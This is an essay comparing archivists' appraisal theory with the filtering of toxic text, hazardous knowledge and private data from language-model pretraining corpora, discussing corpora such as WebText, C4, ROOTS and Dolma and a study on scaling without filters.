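# What archivists' appraisal theory implies for excluding harmful text from pretraining corpora

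## What archivists appraise and what pretraining filters remove

In archival appraisal, archivists decide which records are worth keeping permanently. Governments, companies and families produce far more records than any institution can hold, so archivists keep only some of them, and for about a century they have argued over how to choose. The people who assemble text for training language models now make a similar choice. They gather enormous quantities of text from the web and remove some of it before training, often because it is hateful or could help someone do serious damage. Since 2020 a small literature has treated this filtering as a form of appraisal. If the comparison holds, the archivists' debate about purpose, authority and record-keeping also applies to training data, but advice borrowed from archives may mislead the builders of that data where the comparison fails.

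### Records, archives and appraisal

A record is a document that a person or organization makes or receives during an activity and keeps as evidence of it. Tax ledgers, police reports, office emails and a publisher's letters about a novel are records, but a novel on sale in a bookshop ordinarily is not. An archive is an institution that collects records for later use. Jo and Gebru note in *Lessons from Archives* (2020) that states set up the earliest archives in order to govern, and that archivists began to document ordinary lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s.

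Archives differ from libraries mainly in the weight archivists place on provenance, meaning who created a record, in what activity, and who has held it since. Librarians shelve books by subject, but archivists keep each creator's records together, separate from others' and in the order the creator kept them, because a record is easier to understand alongside the records around it. For example, a researcher reads a police memo declining to open an inquiry differently after finding it filed behind three complaints about the same officer.

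Archivists eventually had to throw material away, and they could not use provenance to decide what to discard. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, date the modern public archive to the years after the French Revolution and describe appraisal as a response to ever-larger collections. Appraisal is only the judgment of the material's worth. Archivists then decide on its disposition, which may mean keeping it, destroying it, restricting access to it, keeping a sample or transferring it to another institution.

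Archivists openly consider cost when deciding what to keep. In borderline cases, the US National Archives directs staff to ask how usable the records still are, what their long-term upkeep would cost and how many there are, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Preserving Digital History*. In *Bots, Seeds and People*, Summers and Punzalan (2016) interviewed archivists and technologists who choose web content for archives, and found that even with digital storage they had to select, partly by personal judgment, because storage, staff and money were limited. Hilary Jenkinson in Britain and T. R. Schellenberg in the United States disagreed about whether archivists should select at all, but selection became ordinary practice.

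Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at Stanford's Hoover Archives in 2019 and described four levels of decisions. First, a mission statement sets the topics. Second, a collection development policy specifies what the archive does and does not collect and where staff should look. Third, in appraisal proper, curators ask whether a body of material fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic, and what value it may have for future generations. Fourth, in processing, after much of the selection is done, staff go through folders or single documents, index them, and may still discard some as private or irrelevant. Committees handle the mission and the policy, and professional curators and processors handle the rest.

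### Pretraining and its filters

In pretraining, a language model learns to write by predicting text. Engineers run a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next word or word fragment. The model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and insults this way. In post-training, engineers train it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. The model may then refuse to explain something it learned in pretraining. Removing text from the corpus before pretraining is an attempt to keep the model from learning its content at all.

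Corpus builders usually start with web pages, often from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects pages in bulk and publishes copies, and then cut the collection down. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes this curation as judging which text is worth learning from. Archivists make a similar judgment about which records are worth keeping. Besides leaving text out, builders can change the proportions in which they mix their sources or the order in which the model trains on them.

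A filter is a rule, word list or classifier that automatically determines which text enters the corpus. Filters for harmful text have two different targets. Toxic text is language that a stated standard defines as hateful, abusive or demeaning. Hazardous knowledge is technical information that helps someone cause serious physical or digital damage, and its wording may be polite.

The bluntest filters exclude whole sites or sections of sites. OpenAI's researchers built WebText, the corpus for their 2019 model GPT-2, by following links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three net upvotes. As Jo and Gebru recount, the researchers also used a block list to avoid subreddits, Reddit's topical forums, with "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content". The list excluded links based on the subreddit where they were posted, regardless of what the linked pages contained,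 so nobody had to read the pages to apply it.

Word-list filters check the text of each document. The filter for C4, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, removed every document that contained even one word on a list of "bad words". The filter for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, also used lists of flagged terms, but removed only documents in which those terms made up a high ratio of the text. The difference is large for long documents. Suppose a court judgment of 10,000 words quotes four slurs, and a forum thread of 200 words contains ten. Flagged words are 0.04% of the judgment and 5% of the thread. C4's rule removes both documents, while a ratio rule with a limit of 1%, for example, removes only the thread.

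A classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled, for instance as toxic or harmless. It scores each new passage, and engineers discard those that score above a threshold they choose. In principle, a classifier can catch abuse that contains no blocklisted word and keep a harmless sentence that contains one. It also reproduces the judgment of whoever labelled the examples, and choosing the threshold is a second judgment. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used both classifiers and rules to filter its corpus Dolma and adjusted them to each source. Archivists have started to use classifiers too. The review *AI in Archival Science* (2024) describes a project in which Fan and colleagues used machine learning to detect hate speech related to COVID-19 while appraising a social media archive.

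### Five specimen documents

Five short documents show how differently these filters can treat harmful words. Four are hypothetical, and the postcard behind the third is real.

1. A racist forum thread, in which users trade slurs and urge one another to harass a local family.
2. A court judgment against one of those users. The judge quotes the worst posts word for word, because the case turns on what they meant.
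3. The caption of a postcard. In June 1920 a white mob in Duluth, Minnesota, lynched three Black circus workers, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. A photographer took a picture of the crowd with the bodies, and people sold it as a postcard. The caption identifies the scene in a sentence or two.
4. A memoir by a transgender woman, who has taken up slurs that strangers once shouted at her and uses them, with affection, for herself and her friends.
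5. A laboratory protocol, written for legitimate research, some steps of which would also help a person who meant to do harm.

If the builders of a corpus put the forum on a block list, they exclude the thread but keep the other four. WebText, however, included only pages linked from Reddit, so blocking a subreddit would also have excluded any judgment that users had linked only from there, along with the abuse it condemned.

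C4's rule removes any document that contains a listed word, so it removes the thread, the judgment and the memoir. A ratio rule would probably keep the judgment, and it could keep or remove the memoir, depending on how often its author uses her friends' words. The caption is likely to pass every word list, since a writer can describe a lynching without a slur.

A toxicity classifier should flag the thread. Whether it also flags the court judgment that quotes the thread depends partly on whether the builders score whole documents or short passages. If a passage contains only the quoted posts, without the judge's reasoning, no classifier can distinguish it from the original thread. None of these filters removes the laboratory protocol, which contains no abuse. Only a filter built for hazardous knowledge would find it.

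### How the two subjects came together

Jo and Gebru proposed that machine learning needed a specialism in collecting and labelling data, and that archives offered a working model. They placed ways of collecting on a scale from "laissez-faire", which takes text in masses without questioning its origin or likely effects, to "interventionist", the approach of a curated archive. They put WebText, their case study, near the laissez-faire end. They inferred that its builders had wanted a large and varied body of text at low cost, and had not aimed for a fair cross-section of English speakers. WebText was collected from links posted on Reddit, whose American users were disproportionately young, male and urban.

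Their remedies follow the Hoover levels fairly closely. They recommend that WebText have a published mission statement, full-time staff bound by a code of ethics, and committees with outside experts to rule on sensitive, extremist and racially targeted material. They also recommend that its builders record each stage of selection. Their sample mission statement for WebText mentions the upvote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia articles, and calls the corpus otherwise "completely non-interventionist". It leaves out the block list of offensive subreddits, which they had described a few paragraphs earlier. The slip is small, but this is the exclusion that a later user of the corpus would most need to know about.

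The paper shows that archives have procedures that machine learning lacked, but not that those procedures pick better text. Jo and Gebru acknowledge some of the drawbacks: expense, delay, and the power that selective collecting gives archivists. In the same year, Schoenebeck and Conway proposed archival appraisal theory as a framework for preserving data in *Data and Power*.

Desai and colleagues treat algorithmic filtering as a kind of appraisal. They first did so in *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data*, the 2023 workshop version of their paper. The 2024 paper compares how the builders of four well-known corpora handled toxic text and other problems.

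| Corpus | Builders | Size and language | Treatment of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI | 0.04 terabytes, English | Block list for sexually explicit and otherwise offensive content |
| The Pile | A grassroots group, later the nonprofit EleutherAI | 0.8 terabytes, English | Mostly documented it and left it in; deliberately passed over some possible sources |
| ROOTS | BigScience, a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | 1.6 terabytes, 59 languages | Removed documents with a high ratio of flagged terms, using terms for different languages |
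| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | 5.4 terabytes, English | Classifiers and rules, customized for each source |

The four groups faced similar problems and handled them in four different ways, so the technology did not determine their choices. The Pile's builders came closest to ordinary archival practice because they kept most of the material and described it. The groups also differed in how much an outsider can check. OpenAI never released WebText and published only a list of its most frequent domains. BigScience released a tool for searching ROOTS, which lets readers find out what went in. The Allen Institute released code for replicating Dolma, which is more useful for finding out what a filter took out.

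From these cases, Desai and colleagues argue that neither filtering text nor leaving it alone is neutral. Excluding documents because they contain certain words is at least partly a decision about who or what matters. Including everything and publishing the result may lend hateful text some standing and help it circulate. An earlier audit of C4, which they cite, gives the claim about filtering a good deal of support, because it found that the word list disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities. The claim about including everything is more of a conjecture. They do show that corpora spread beyond their makers' control. Academic researchers built BookCorpus, Google's researchers reused it to train the language model BERT, and copies remained available after its creators had stopped distributing it. This is evidence that text in a corpus circulates, but not that anyone thinks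 better of a racist post because it is in one.

Other researchers have taken up provenance. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarizes an article in which Frances Corry traces how archival theory shaped the way AI researchers document their datasets and asks whether archives could in turn learn from AI documentation. In *Archives as Data and Data as Archives*, Maemura considers how four properties that have set archival collections apart (authenticity, interrelatedness, provenance and uniqueness) apply to the datasets behind AI models. The introduction to Cambridge University Press' special issue *AI & Archives* cautiously describes an "archival turn" in AI research.

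Interrelatedness is the property that conflicts most with filtering. In AI work, "provenance" tends to mean a dataset's lineage, especially who holds the rights to it. Archivists also use the word for the ties among records from the same source. A filter that scores one page at a time can't take those ties into account. It may drop a forum thread and keep the court judgment that quotes it, or the reverse. Because most corpora carry little or no information about where a text came from, later users can't reconnect the two.

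### Where the comparison breaks

When an archivist turns down the only copy of a letter, its owner may destroy it, and historians lose it for good. Excluding a web page from a corpus is much milder in this respect, because the page stays where it was and later builders can often reverse the decision. The court still has its judgment, and the memoir is still in print. Desai and colleagues point to an exception. Web pages change and disappear, so a crawled corpus may end up with the only surviving copy of one. Of the five specimens, the forum thread is at the greatest risk, because forums close and moderators delete posts. Even then, filtering a copy of the crawl leaves the crawl itself intact. A corpus is also a poor substitute for a web archive because it usually keeps the text and drops the images, so the Duluth caption would survive without the photograph.

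The second difference between archives and pretraining is the reader. Someone who orders a box in a reading room sees one document at a time, with its neighbours and an archivist's description. Archivists depend on this when they deal with hateful material. Desai and colleagues describe how they consult experts and members of the groups concerned, mark offensive language, sometimes annotate it, and write notes that put a collection in context. A model in pretraining absorbs statistical patterns from as many as billions of documents, and any one document usually changes it very little. It is therefore more useful to ask what happens to a model that has seen no judgments of this kind than to ask what this particular judgment is worth. Experiments are needed to find out whether a note beside a hateful text makes any difference to a model, because archivists' experience with human readers does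 not settle the question.

Single texts sometimes matter to a model. Desai and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who got GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, with the greatest risk for sequences that occurred many times. A text's value can also change during training, which has no obvious counterpart in appraisal theory. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that data that helped form an ability may later become redundant, while other material becomes useful only once the model has learned what it builds on.

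Archivists keep records for readers and questions they cannot foresee. Builders of a corpus mostly want a model to do better at tasks they can name, and many of them, as Jo and Gebru stress, work for companies with products to sell. Builders can train one model with the disputed text and another without it, and compare the two. Archivists have never been able to compare future scholarship with and without a file they destroyed. But the builders' comparison measures only what they thought to test. A memoir that adds nothing to a model's scores could still be valuable to a reader who later asks the model how transgender women in her city talked to one another.

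The contrast in purpose is weaker for published corpora. The Pile's builders trained their own models on it, and other groups then trained many more, including LLaMA. People kept using it after a copyright complaint led to its removal from the web. Anyone who releases a corpus has unknown future users, as an archivist does, and so has more reason to think like one than does a company that trains a single product and keeps its data private.

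Scale may be the most practical difference. A single reader working 2,000 hours a year, at one minute per document, would need about 67 years to read WebText's roughly eight million documents. Dolma is 135 times as large and would take about 9,000 years. A committee cannot appraise such a corpus document by document, as Hoover's staff sometimes do with a folder, but it can choose sources, write rules, set thresholds and read samples. Most of that work is closer to writing a mission statement and a collection policy than to examining what is in a box.

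## Deciding whether to select at all

The Pile's builders mostly left toxic text in, and an old argument from archivists would support that choice. In his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), Hilary Jenkinson argued that archivists should keep what they received and leave selection to others. Eastwood (2004), in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*, reports that archivists have condemned this idea almost universally, since they now appraise records routinely. But some parts of the argument have held up much better than others.

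### Jenkinson's argument

Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, shows that Jenkinson was aware of how many records modern offices produce, though critics sometimes describe him as a medievalist who never noticed. Jenkinson wrote the manual because of the records of the First World War, which by an estimate he cited were as bulky as everything the Public Record Office then held.

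Jenkinson began with the reasons records exist. A clerk writes a letter to get something done, and the office files it in case someone needs it again. Neither is done with historians in mind, so the letter can't be an attempt to mislead them. He called this quality impartiality. As Eastwood explains, an impartial record isn't necessarily honest. A clerk may lie to a minister, but the lie is meant for the minister, and a historian who understands the office can often work out why the clerk told it.

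Archivists damage this quality when they select records. An archivist who destroys a document as useless brings "an element of his personal judgement" into the collection, and the surviving files partly reflect what that archivist expected future readers to want. The loss also makes the remaining records harder to interpret. Jenkinson did not think historians would do better, since they would favour their own research interests.

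He also objected that nobody can know which records future historians will find most useful. This objection would apply even to a perfectly fair archivist, and it does not depend on whether records are impartial.

Someone still had to reduce the volume of records, and Jenkinson gave that job to the office that made them. It could destroy whatever its own business no longer required, as long as new staff could carry on from the files if an accident wiped out the entire office. Duranti (1994), in *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory*, stresses his condition that the office must "refrain from thinking of itself as a body producing historical evidence". If a police department throws out old complaints because it has no further use for them, the gap is evidence of how the department worked, whereas a gap left by an archivist is evidence about the archivist.

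### Schellenberg's reply

T. R. Schellenberg worked at the US National Archives, which opened in 1934 with a large backlog. According to Tschan, the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), Schellenberg argued that no government could afford to house and staff so many records, and that keeping everything would not help scholars because they could not find their way through it.

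The point about scholars is a stronger objection to Jenkinson than the point about cost. Cost alone would make selection a regrettable necessity, but Schellenberg thought a smaller archive could be better because people could use it. He believed that archivists, who were mostly trained as historians, could judge historical value if they consulted specialists, and he divided that value into classes. He also partly answered the charge of bias by arguing that if archives judged differently, one would preserve what another discarded. But he admitted that the importance of records lay "in the realm of the imponderable".

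Jenkinson called these ideas "dangerous", and Schellenberg called Jenkinson "an old fossil", but they differed less in practice. During the Second World War, when Britain was salvaging paper, Jenkinson told archivists to encourage "intelligent elimination". Near the end of his career he conceded that selection for research was inevitable, though he still wanted someone other than the archivist to do it.

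Britain tried something close to his scheme. *The Evolution of Basic Appraisal Principles* (Kolsrud, 1992) describes the system that a government committee under Sir James Grigg proposed in 1954. Each department reviewed its papers after five years and destroyed those it no longer needed. The committee expected departments to destroy 50 to 90 percent of their papers at this stage. Professional appraisers considered historical value only at a second review, after 25 years. The committee assumed that papers a department soon stopped needing were unlikely to matter to historians. In 1981 an official report criticized the system heavily, and the Keeper of Public Records told Kolsrud he considered it "a complete failure". This was one official's opinion, and nobody could measure what historians had lost because the papers were gone.

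### The creator's hand in the record

Schellenberg's reply leaves Jenkinson's idea of impartiality largely intact, but later critics challenged it directly. If the office decides what survives, it shapes the record, and it may have more to hide than an archivist does. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook warned that Jenkinson's approach would let "administrative whim or state ideology" corrupt what archives inherit, as Hohmann (2016) recounts in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*.

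Verne Harris, who joined South Africa's State Archives Service in 1985, describes in his talk *Seeing (in) Blindness* how the apartheid state destroyed records on a large scale between 1990 and 1994 to keep them from a future democratic government. The officials broke Jenkinson's condition because they were thinking about what later readers would learn, but Jenkinson's scheme gave nobody outside the office the power to check their motives.

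Harris argues in *Claiming Less, Delivering More* that even a complete set of South Africa's records would give only "a sliver of a window" into the country's experience. The offices that make records destroy many of them, on purpose or by accident. Archivists then choose from what is left, and South Africa's National Archives aimed to preserve 5% of public records. Many of those will eventually decay. A researcher therefore sees "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver", Harris's best-known image. Harris concedes in *The archival sliver* that the influence of power on archives is most obvious under oppression and during rapid political change, which makes South Africa an extreme case, but his account of successive losses also applies to less troubled countries.

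Jenkinson's defenders have a reasonable answer to part of this. Hohmann argues that Jenkinson's theory of appraisal was incomplete, not mistaken. Jenkinson never claimed that offices kept tidy or fair files, only that the surviving files were the real product of what the offices did, bias included. She also credits him with showing that selection always loses something, which archivists who have to select should know.

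Duranti goes further. She accepts selection when it is part of an office's routine, such as when a complete document replaces its notes and sketches, but she objects to assigning value to records afterwards because that means judging their content. She also recognizes that Jenkinson's condition is fragile, because creators who become too aware of their documents' power may start to write or alter them for posterity. Other archivists, in *The Archivist's New Clothes*, call the conception of archives taught at her university "deeply flawed" and prefer the broader, more practical American tradition.

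The defence works for a narrow kind of evidence. Files that a police department kept for its own use can show how the department behaved. They are a much poorer guide to the people it policed, especially those who never filed a complaint because they expected nobody to read it. There is little dispute, however, that archivists can't foresee what researchers will need. Hans Booms, a German archivist, wanted a far more active profession than Jenkinson did, but he also rejected appraisal based on future research needs and said it would require archivists to be clairvoyant.

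### An unfiltered crawl is already a selection

Jenkinson's argument does not fully apply to training data because a web crawl differs from an office's files. Only some web pages are impartial in his sense. The members of the racist forum wrote for one another, so their thread is good evidence of how they talked. But the memoirist wrote for strangers, as do advertisers and people who word pages to rank well in search engines.

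The crawl as a whole fits Jenkinson's definition of archives badly. An outsider copied the pages from millions of sites, whereas his definition requires a person or office to have accumulated them in the course of its work. The copies also lack most of their original context. Jenkinson feared that selection would reduce archives to mere "Collections", but a crawl is already a collection before anyone selects from it.

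The text in a web crawl is the result of several earlier selections. Someone had to write it and publish it on the open web. Usually someone else had to link to it, because crawlers find most pages by following links. The crawler then had to reach the page, which it often can't do if there is a login or paywall, or if the site's owner has asked crawlers to stay away. Finally, software had to extract the text. A crawl is therefore closer to what Harris calls a sliver, a small surviving part of a larger record, than to Jenkinson's idea of records that an office accumulates in the course of its work.

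An unfiltered crawl can be lopsided, as the specimen documents show. The thread is on an open forum and could pass every stage. The judgment might be in a subscription database and the laboratory protocol in a paywalled journal, while the memoir might appear only as a publisher's blurb. A builder who used the crawl unfiltered would then get the abuse without the judge's account of it. Declining to filter leaves the earlier choices of publishers, linkers and crawler operators in place. That may be sensible, but the builder has to defend it on grounds other than impartiality.

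### Training on everything

One such ground would be that unfiltered text makes better models. Most builders have assumed the opposite and filtered heavily for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this assumption and found that with enough compute, not filtering worked best. The title refers to a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods built on human expertise tend to lose to simpler ones as computing power grows.

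Their source was a version of Common Crawl containing 240 trillion tokens, or words and word fragments. Nobody at a university can train on all of that, so they drew random samples of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, or internal numbers, and often ran the same sample through a model many times. For each dataset D they wanted the best result that any amount of computing could get out of it:

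L\*(D) = min ℓ(D, M, N)

Here ℓ is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and the minimum is over all model sizes M and numbers of training steps N. In practice they increased both until the gains levelled off or the computing budget ran out.

On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter required at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of", and kept 50.4% of the tokens. Others removed repetitive or non-English documents. RefinedWeb, a standard combination of such rules, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier and removes duplicates, kept 2.1%.

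The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any of the five filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model trained on it showed no sign of ever catching up with models of the same size trained on the four looser versions. DCLM-Baseline might have done worse only because so little text remained after filtering, so Mohri and colleagues tested it again with roughly ten times as many tokens, but the unfiltered text still gave better results.

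Larger samples need more training to overtake RefinedWeb. A model of a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating from such crossing points, the researchers project that the full 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The projection extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, so the date is much less certain than the trend. The researchers expect filtering to remain important until computing budgets reach the projected crossing point.

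They also added deliberate junk, in one test by shuffling the words of extra web documents and mixing in up to eight times the volume of the original sample. Small models got worse. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better than it did without the junk in every mixture except the largest, where it was still improving when training stopped. Their explanation is that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

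False text that looks reliable is another matter, and a simple model in the paper's appendix shows when removing it pays. Suppose that a share p of the relevant training examples give the right answer, and that a filter keeps a share r of the right examples and w of the wrong ones. Filtering then improves the prediction by

−log(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

which is positive only if the filter keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. If p is 0.9, a perfect filter gains about 0.11. A poor one that keeps 20% of the right examples and 40% of the wrong ones loses about 0.10. In a brief check of four subjects, such as astronomy and world religions, web documents that supported the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. If that holds widely, even an excellent filter has little to gain.

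### Why better performance does not settle the question of harm

A builder cannot decide from any of this whether to keep the forum thread. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three bodies of text: the English part of C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic texts. Because C4's word list was used to remove pages containing the listed slurs, a model could become fluent in those slurs and its score on C4 would barely change. Mohri and colleagues did not test a filter aimed specifically at toxic text or hazardous knowledge, or measure whether their models were abusive or helped with dangerous requests.

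When knowledge is hazardous, good performance can be a problem. The formula above counts an accurate laboratory protocol as a right example, and a model that has learned it well is both better at prediction and more useful to someone who means harm. The shuffling experiment is a little worrying because, if large models can learn from scrambled documents, they may also learn dangerous facts from fragments that a filter has missed. This is an inference, since the junk in the experiment was ordinary web text.

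The models also had no post-training, so the study can't show whether later training would suppress what they had absorbed. Some researchers argue that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards, a claim that needs separate experiments.

The study makes it harder to defend a filter by claiming that the discarded text was worthless, at least for very large models. Someone who removes text because it is harmful should expect to lose something useful with it, and has to argue that the reduction in harm is worth the loss. The loss may be small, because a filter for harmful text might remove far less than the study's five filters, which removed between half and 98% of the tokens.

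### What is left of Jenkinson's case

Jenkinson's claim about foresight still holds, and Mohri and colleagues give it some unexpected support. People who built quality filters judged which text a model could use, tested their judgment on the models they could afford, and were wrong about larger ones. Builders who exclude the memoir because it doesn't improve scores on any current test could make the same mistake. They can reverse the exclusion if they still have the original crawl.

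His conclusion that the keeper should abstain from selecting does not hold for a crawl. It depended on an impartial body of records that selection would spoil, and a crawl was never impartial. It also depended on ignorance of future use, but builders can foresee some uses better than others. They can't say what a historian will want from the forum thread in fifty years, but they may have good reason to think that some steps of the laboratory protocol would help a poisoner now. When they can identify a harm that specific, uncertainty about other uses is a better reason to remove as little as possible than to remove nothing.

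## Stating the purpose and the kinds of harm

Corpus builders who want to remove as little as possible still have to state what the corpus is for and which harm each exclusion would prevent. Archivists have written a great deal about how an institution's purpose gives records their value, but their appraisal schemes include much less about the damage a record can do. Builders can therefore use the archivists' account of value but need a separate account of harm.

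### Schellenberg's values and tests

Schellenberg started from the fact that offices and researchers want records for different reasons. A tax office needs a company's return to collect the tax, and he called this the return's primary value. An economist who reads the return fifty years later has a use for it that the office never intended. Schellenberg called this secondary value and thought archives existed to preserve records that have it.

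Schellenberg divided secondary value into two kinds. Evidential value is a record's worth as evidence of how its creator was organized and acted, and informational value is its worth for the information it contains about people, things and events. A police department's instructions for handling complaints have mostly evidential value, while a complaint describing conditions in a tenement has mostly informational value. Many records have both, and Schellenberg said he separated the two only for the sake of discussion. He used "evidential" to mean that a record was evidence of something important about its creator, not that it was trustworthy, which was Jenkinson's concern.

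Schellenberg wanted archives to keep a minimum of evidential records even if nobody could foresee a use for them, because an accountable government should preserve evidence of how it worked. Boles and Young (1985), in *Exploring the Black Box*, object that he took this priority from the law governing the US National Archives, and that other institutions have other purposes. They see evidential value as only information about one subject, the parent organization. Their criticism is fair, and it means that corpus builders can't adopt Schellenberg's categories without first deciding what their own collection is for.

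Schellenberg proposed three tests of informational value: uniqueness, form and importance. Information is unique if no other source gives it as fully or as conveniently. When archivists applied this test to about 100,000 cubic feet of corporate tax returns, they found better sources for studying the economy and any important company. Form covers how concentrated the information is, how well the records are arranged and whether an outsider can read them. Importance depends on who will want the records and why. Schellenberg put it last because archivists can check uniqueness and form against facts but have to guess at importance.

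Schellenberg did not think anyone could make such standards exact. In his conclusions he calls complete consistency in judging informational value "as undesirable as it is impossible of accomplishment", since a record worthless to one archive may be valuable to another. But he did not want archivists to rely on intuition instead. They should establish what the records contain and what other sources cover the same ground before consulting specialists, and then moderate what the specialists ask for, because an ingenious scholar can find a reason to keep almost anything.

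A filter, unlike an archivist, needs an exact rule. Schellenberg's scheme allows for this, since he thought archivists could precisely identify the types of records that met a general standard. Builders can likewise state a purpose in general terms and then choose a threshold to serve it, as long as they are willing to change the threshold if it works badly for that purpose.

His case for disagreement between institutions is harder to apply to pretraining corpora. It works only if somebody else keeps what one archive discards, and builders who copy C4's public word list also copy its mistakes. For dangerous information, disagreement may defeat the purpose of filtering. If one company excludes the laboratory protocol and another trains on it, a poisoner can use the second company's model.

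### Judging records by use and cost

Some archivists have looked to readers' requests for a firmer basis for appraisal. Greene (1998), in *The Surest Proof*, describes a two-month study at the Minnesota Historical Society, where business records filled nearly 60% of the manuscript shelves but drew 39% of requests. The accounts of two railroads took up a tenth of the manuscript collection, and hardly anyone asked for them. Greene wanted archives to get the most use, by the widest variety of users, from the smallest quantity of records. They would not keep a large, little-used series unless someone made a case for it.

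The society applied similar reasoning to the papers of members of Congress and destroyed more than 1,200 cubic feet, reducing the affected collections by an average of 65%. Greene reports that neither politicians nor researchers had complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the society lost nothing, because only a few years had passed and researchers rarely miss files they never knew about.

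The main objection is that past use predicts future use poorly. Greene attributes it to Benedict, who argued in *Invitation to a Bonfire* (1984) that researchers' interests change and that a bad catalogue can hide a good collection. Greene replied that the same reasoning would forbid archivists to discard anything. He has a point, but his reply doesn't make past use a better predictor. He also conceded that most of his users were educated white people from the middle and upper classes, so archivists who simply counted requests could neglect the records of powerless minorities.

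Builders who choose text based on users' most common questions run the same risk with the transgender woman's memoir. They also face a problem that Greene did not, because a count of requests for the laboratory protocol would include requests from poisoners. Greene treated both hobbyists' and scholars' uses as legitimate, which is reasonable in a reading room.

Boles and Young had earlier treated use as one part of a larger calculation. They weigh the value of the information against the cost of keeping it, and then consider how the decision would affect the archive's relations with donors, researchers and others. Each institution sets the weights in its own policy. Their example is 92 linear feet of correspondence from the deans of the University of Michigan's medical school. Between half and two-thirds of it was routine paper, but it also contained unexpected letters from doctors selling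 their practices and from towns looking for a doctor. The archivists had graduate students remove the routine items one by one, because the improvement justified the labour.

A corpus builder could use the same calculation with one large addition, the harm to people whom the records mention. Those people enter Boles and Young's scheme mainly as a reason to restrict access, or as people whose displeasure could harm the archive. An archivist can put off much of the harm a file might do by closing it for fifty years, but a builder can't close a page to a model that has already been trained on it, and so has to weigh the harm before training.

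### What a hateful text is worth

Schellenberg's values fit web text only loosely, but they are still useful. The forum thread's primary value was to its users, who wanted to abuse a family. What they say about the family is probably false, so the thread has almost no informational value. But it has considerable evidential value, because it shows which words such people use, how they hint at violence and how they encourage one another. A model needs such evidence to recognize abuse, though only experiments can show how much it needs and whether quotations in other documents would be enough.

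The value of abusive threads lies mostly in having many of them. Schellenberg thought the same of most government records, and he describes how archivists kept 3% of the files on a Depression-era farm loan program by choosing typical counties. Someone building a pretraining corpus may likewise want a varied sample of abusive threads, but not every one.

Uniqueness has a different effect when the information itself is dangerous. Removing one protocol achieves very little if hundreds of textbooks explain the same procedure. If only one page explains it, that uniqueness gives a builder the strongest reason to remove the page, though it is also an archivist's strongest reason to keep it.

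How strong the reasons are for keeping a text depends on the purpose of the corpus. A company training a model to moderate comments has a good reason to keep the thread, but one training a small arithmetic tutor for children has almost none. A purpose such as "to train safe and useful models" would not help either company decide. A better one would be "to train general English models that can recognize abuse and explain its history, without helping anyone make weapons", which gives a reason to keep the court judgment and to examine the protocol. People who publish a corpus for unknown users can't be so specific about benefits, but they can still state which harms they mean to prevent.

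### Four kinds of harmful text

Builders often call very different kinds of text harmful. It helps to ask who would be hurt, and whether the harm would come from a model's output, from what the model enables someone to do, or from the builder's possession of the text.

**Toxic expression** mainly does harm through a model's output. A model that has learned to write abuse may direct it at a user or supply it to someone who wants to harass others. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had six models without post-training continue the openings of 10,376 passages from web pages. When an opening was harmless or only discussed hatred or violence, the models produced toxic text on that subject about 7% of the time. When the opening was already toxic, the figure was 65%, but this is less informative because the researchers judged the opening and the continuation together.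 They also chose the openings to provoke toxic continuations, so neither figure shows how often this happens in ordinary use.

**Hazardous knowledge** does harm by increasing what a person can do, and the victims may never have used the model. The harm also depends on what the person already knew and could find elsewhere, which makes it much harder to estimate than the harm of an insult. Whether removing the text reduces a model's ability is a separate, experimental question.

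**Exposure of private persons** can happen when a model outputs an address or medical detail it has memorized. It can also happen without a model, if builders publish a searchable corpus. The text may be true, polite and harmless to everyone except the person it identifies. Models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so deleting one copy of a widely copied address may accomplish little.

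**Material that is illegal to hold** is a problem before training begins. The clearest case is sexual images of children. Copying and keeping them wrongs the children again, and is a crime in most countries. The law on text varies more. In Britain, for example, it can be an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Builders who download a crawl before filtering it hold whatever it contains. Research value might justify keeping the forum thread, but it doesn't by itself make illegal material lawful to keep.

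A single document can belong under several of these headings. If a user of the racist forum posts the family's address, the thread is toxic and also exposes private persons. Deleting the slurs would leave the address, which is the more dangerous part.

### Text that expresses harm and text that discusses it

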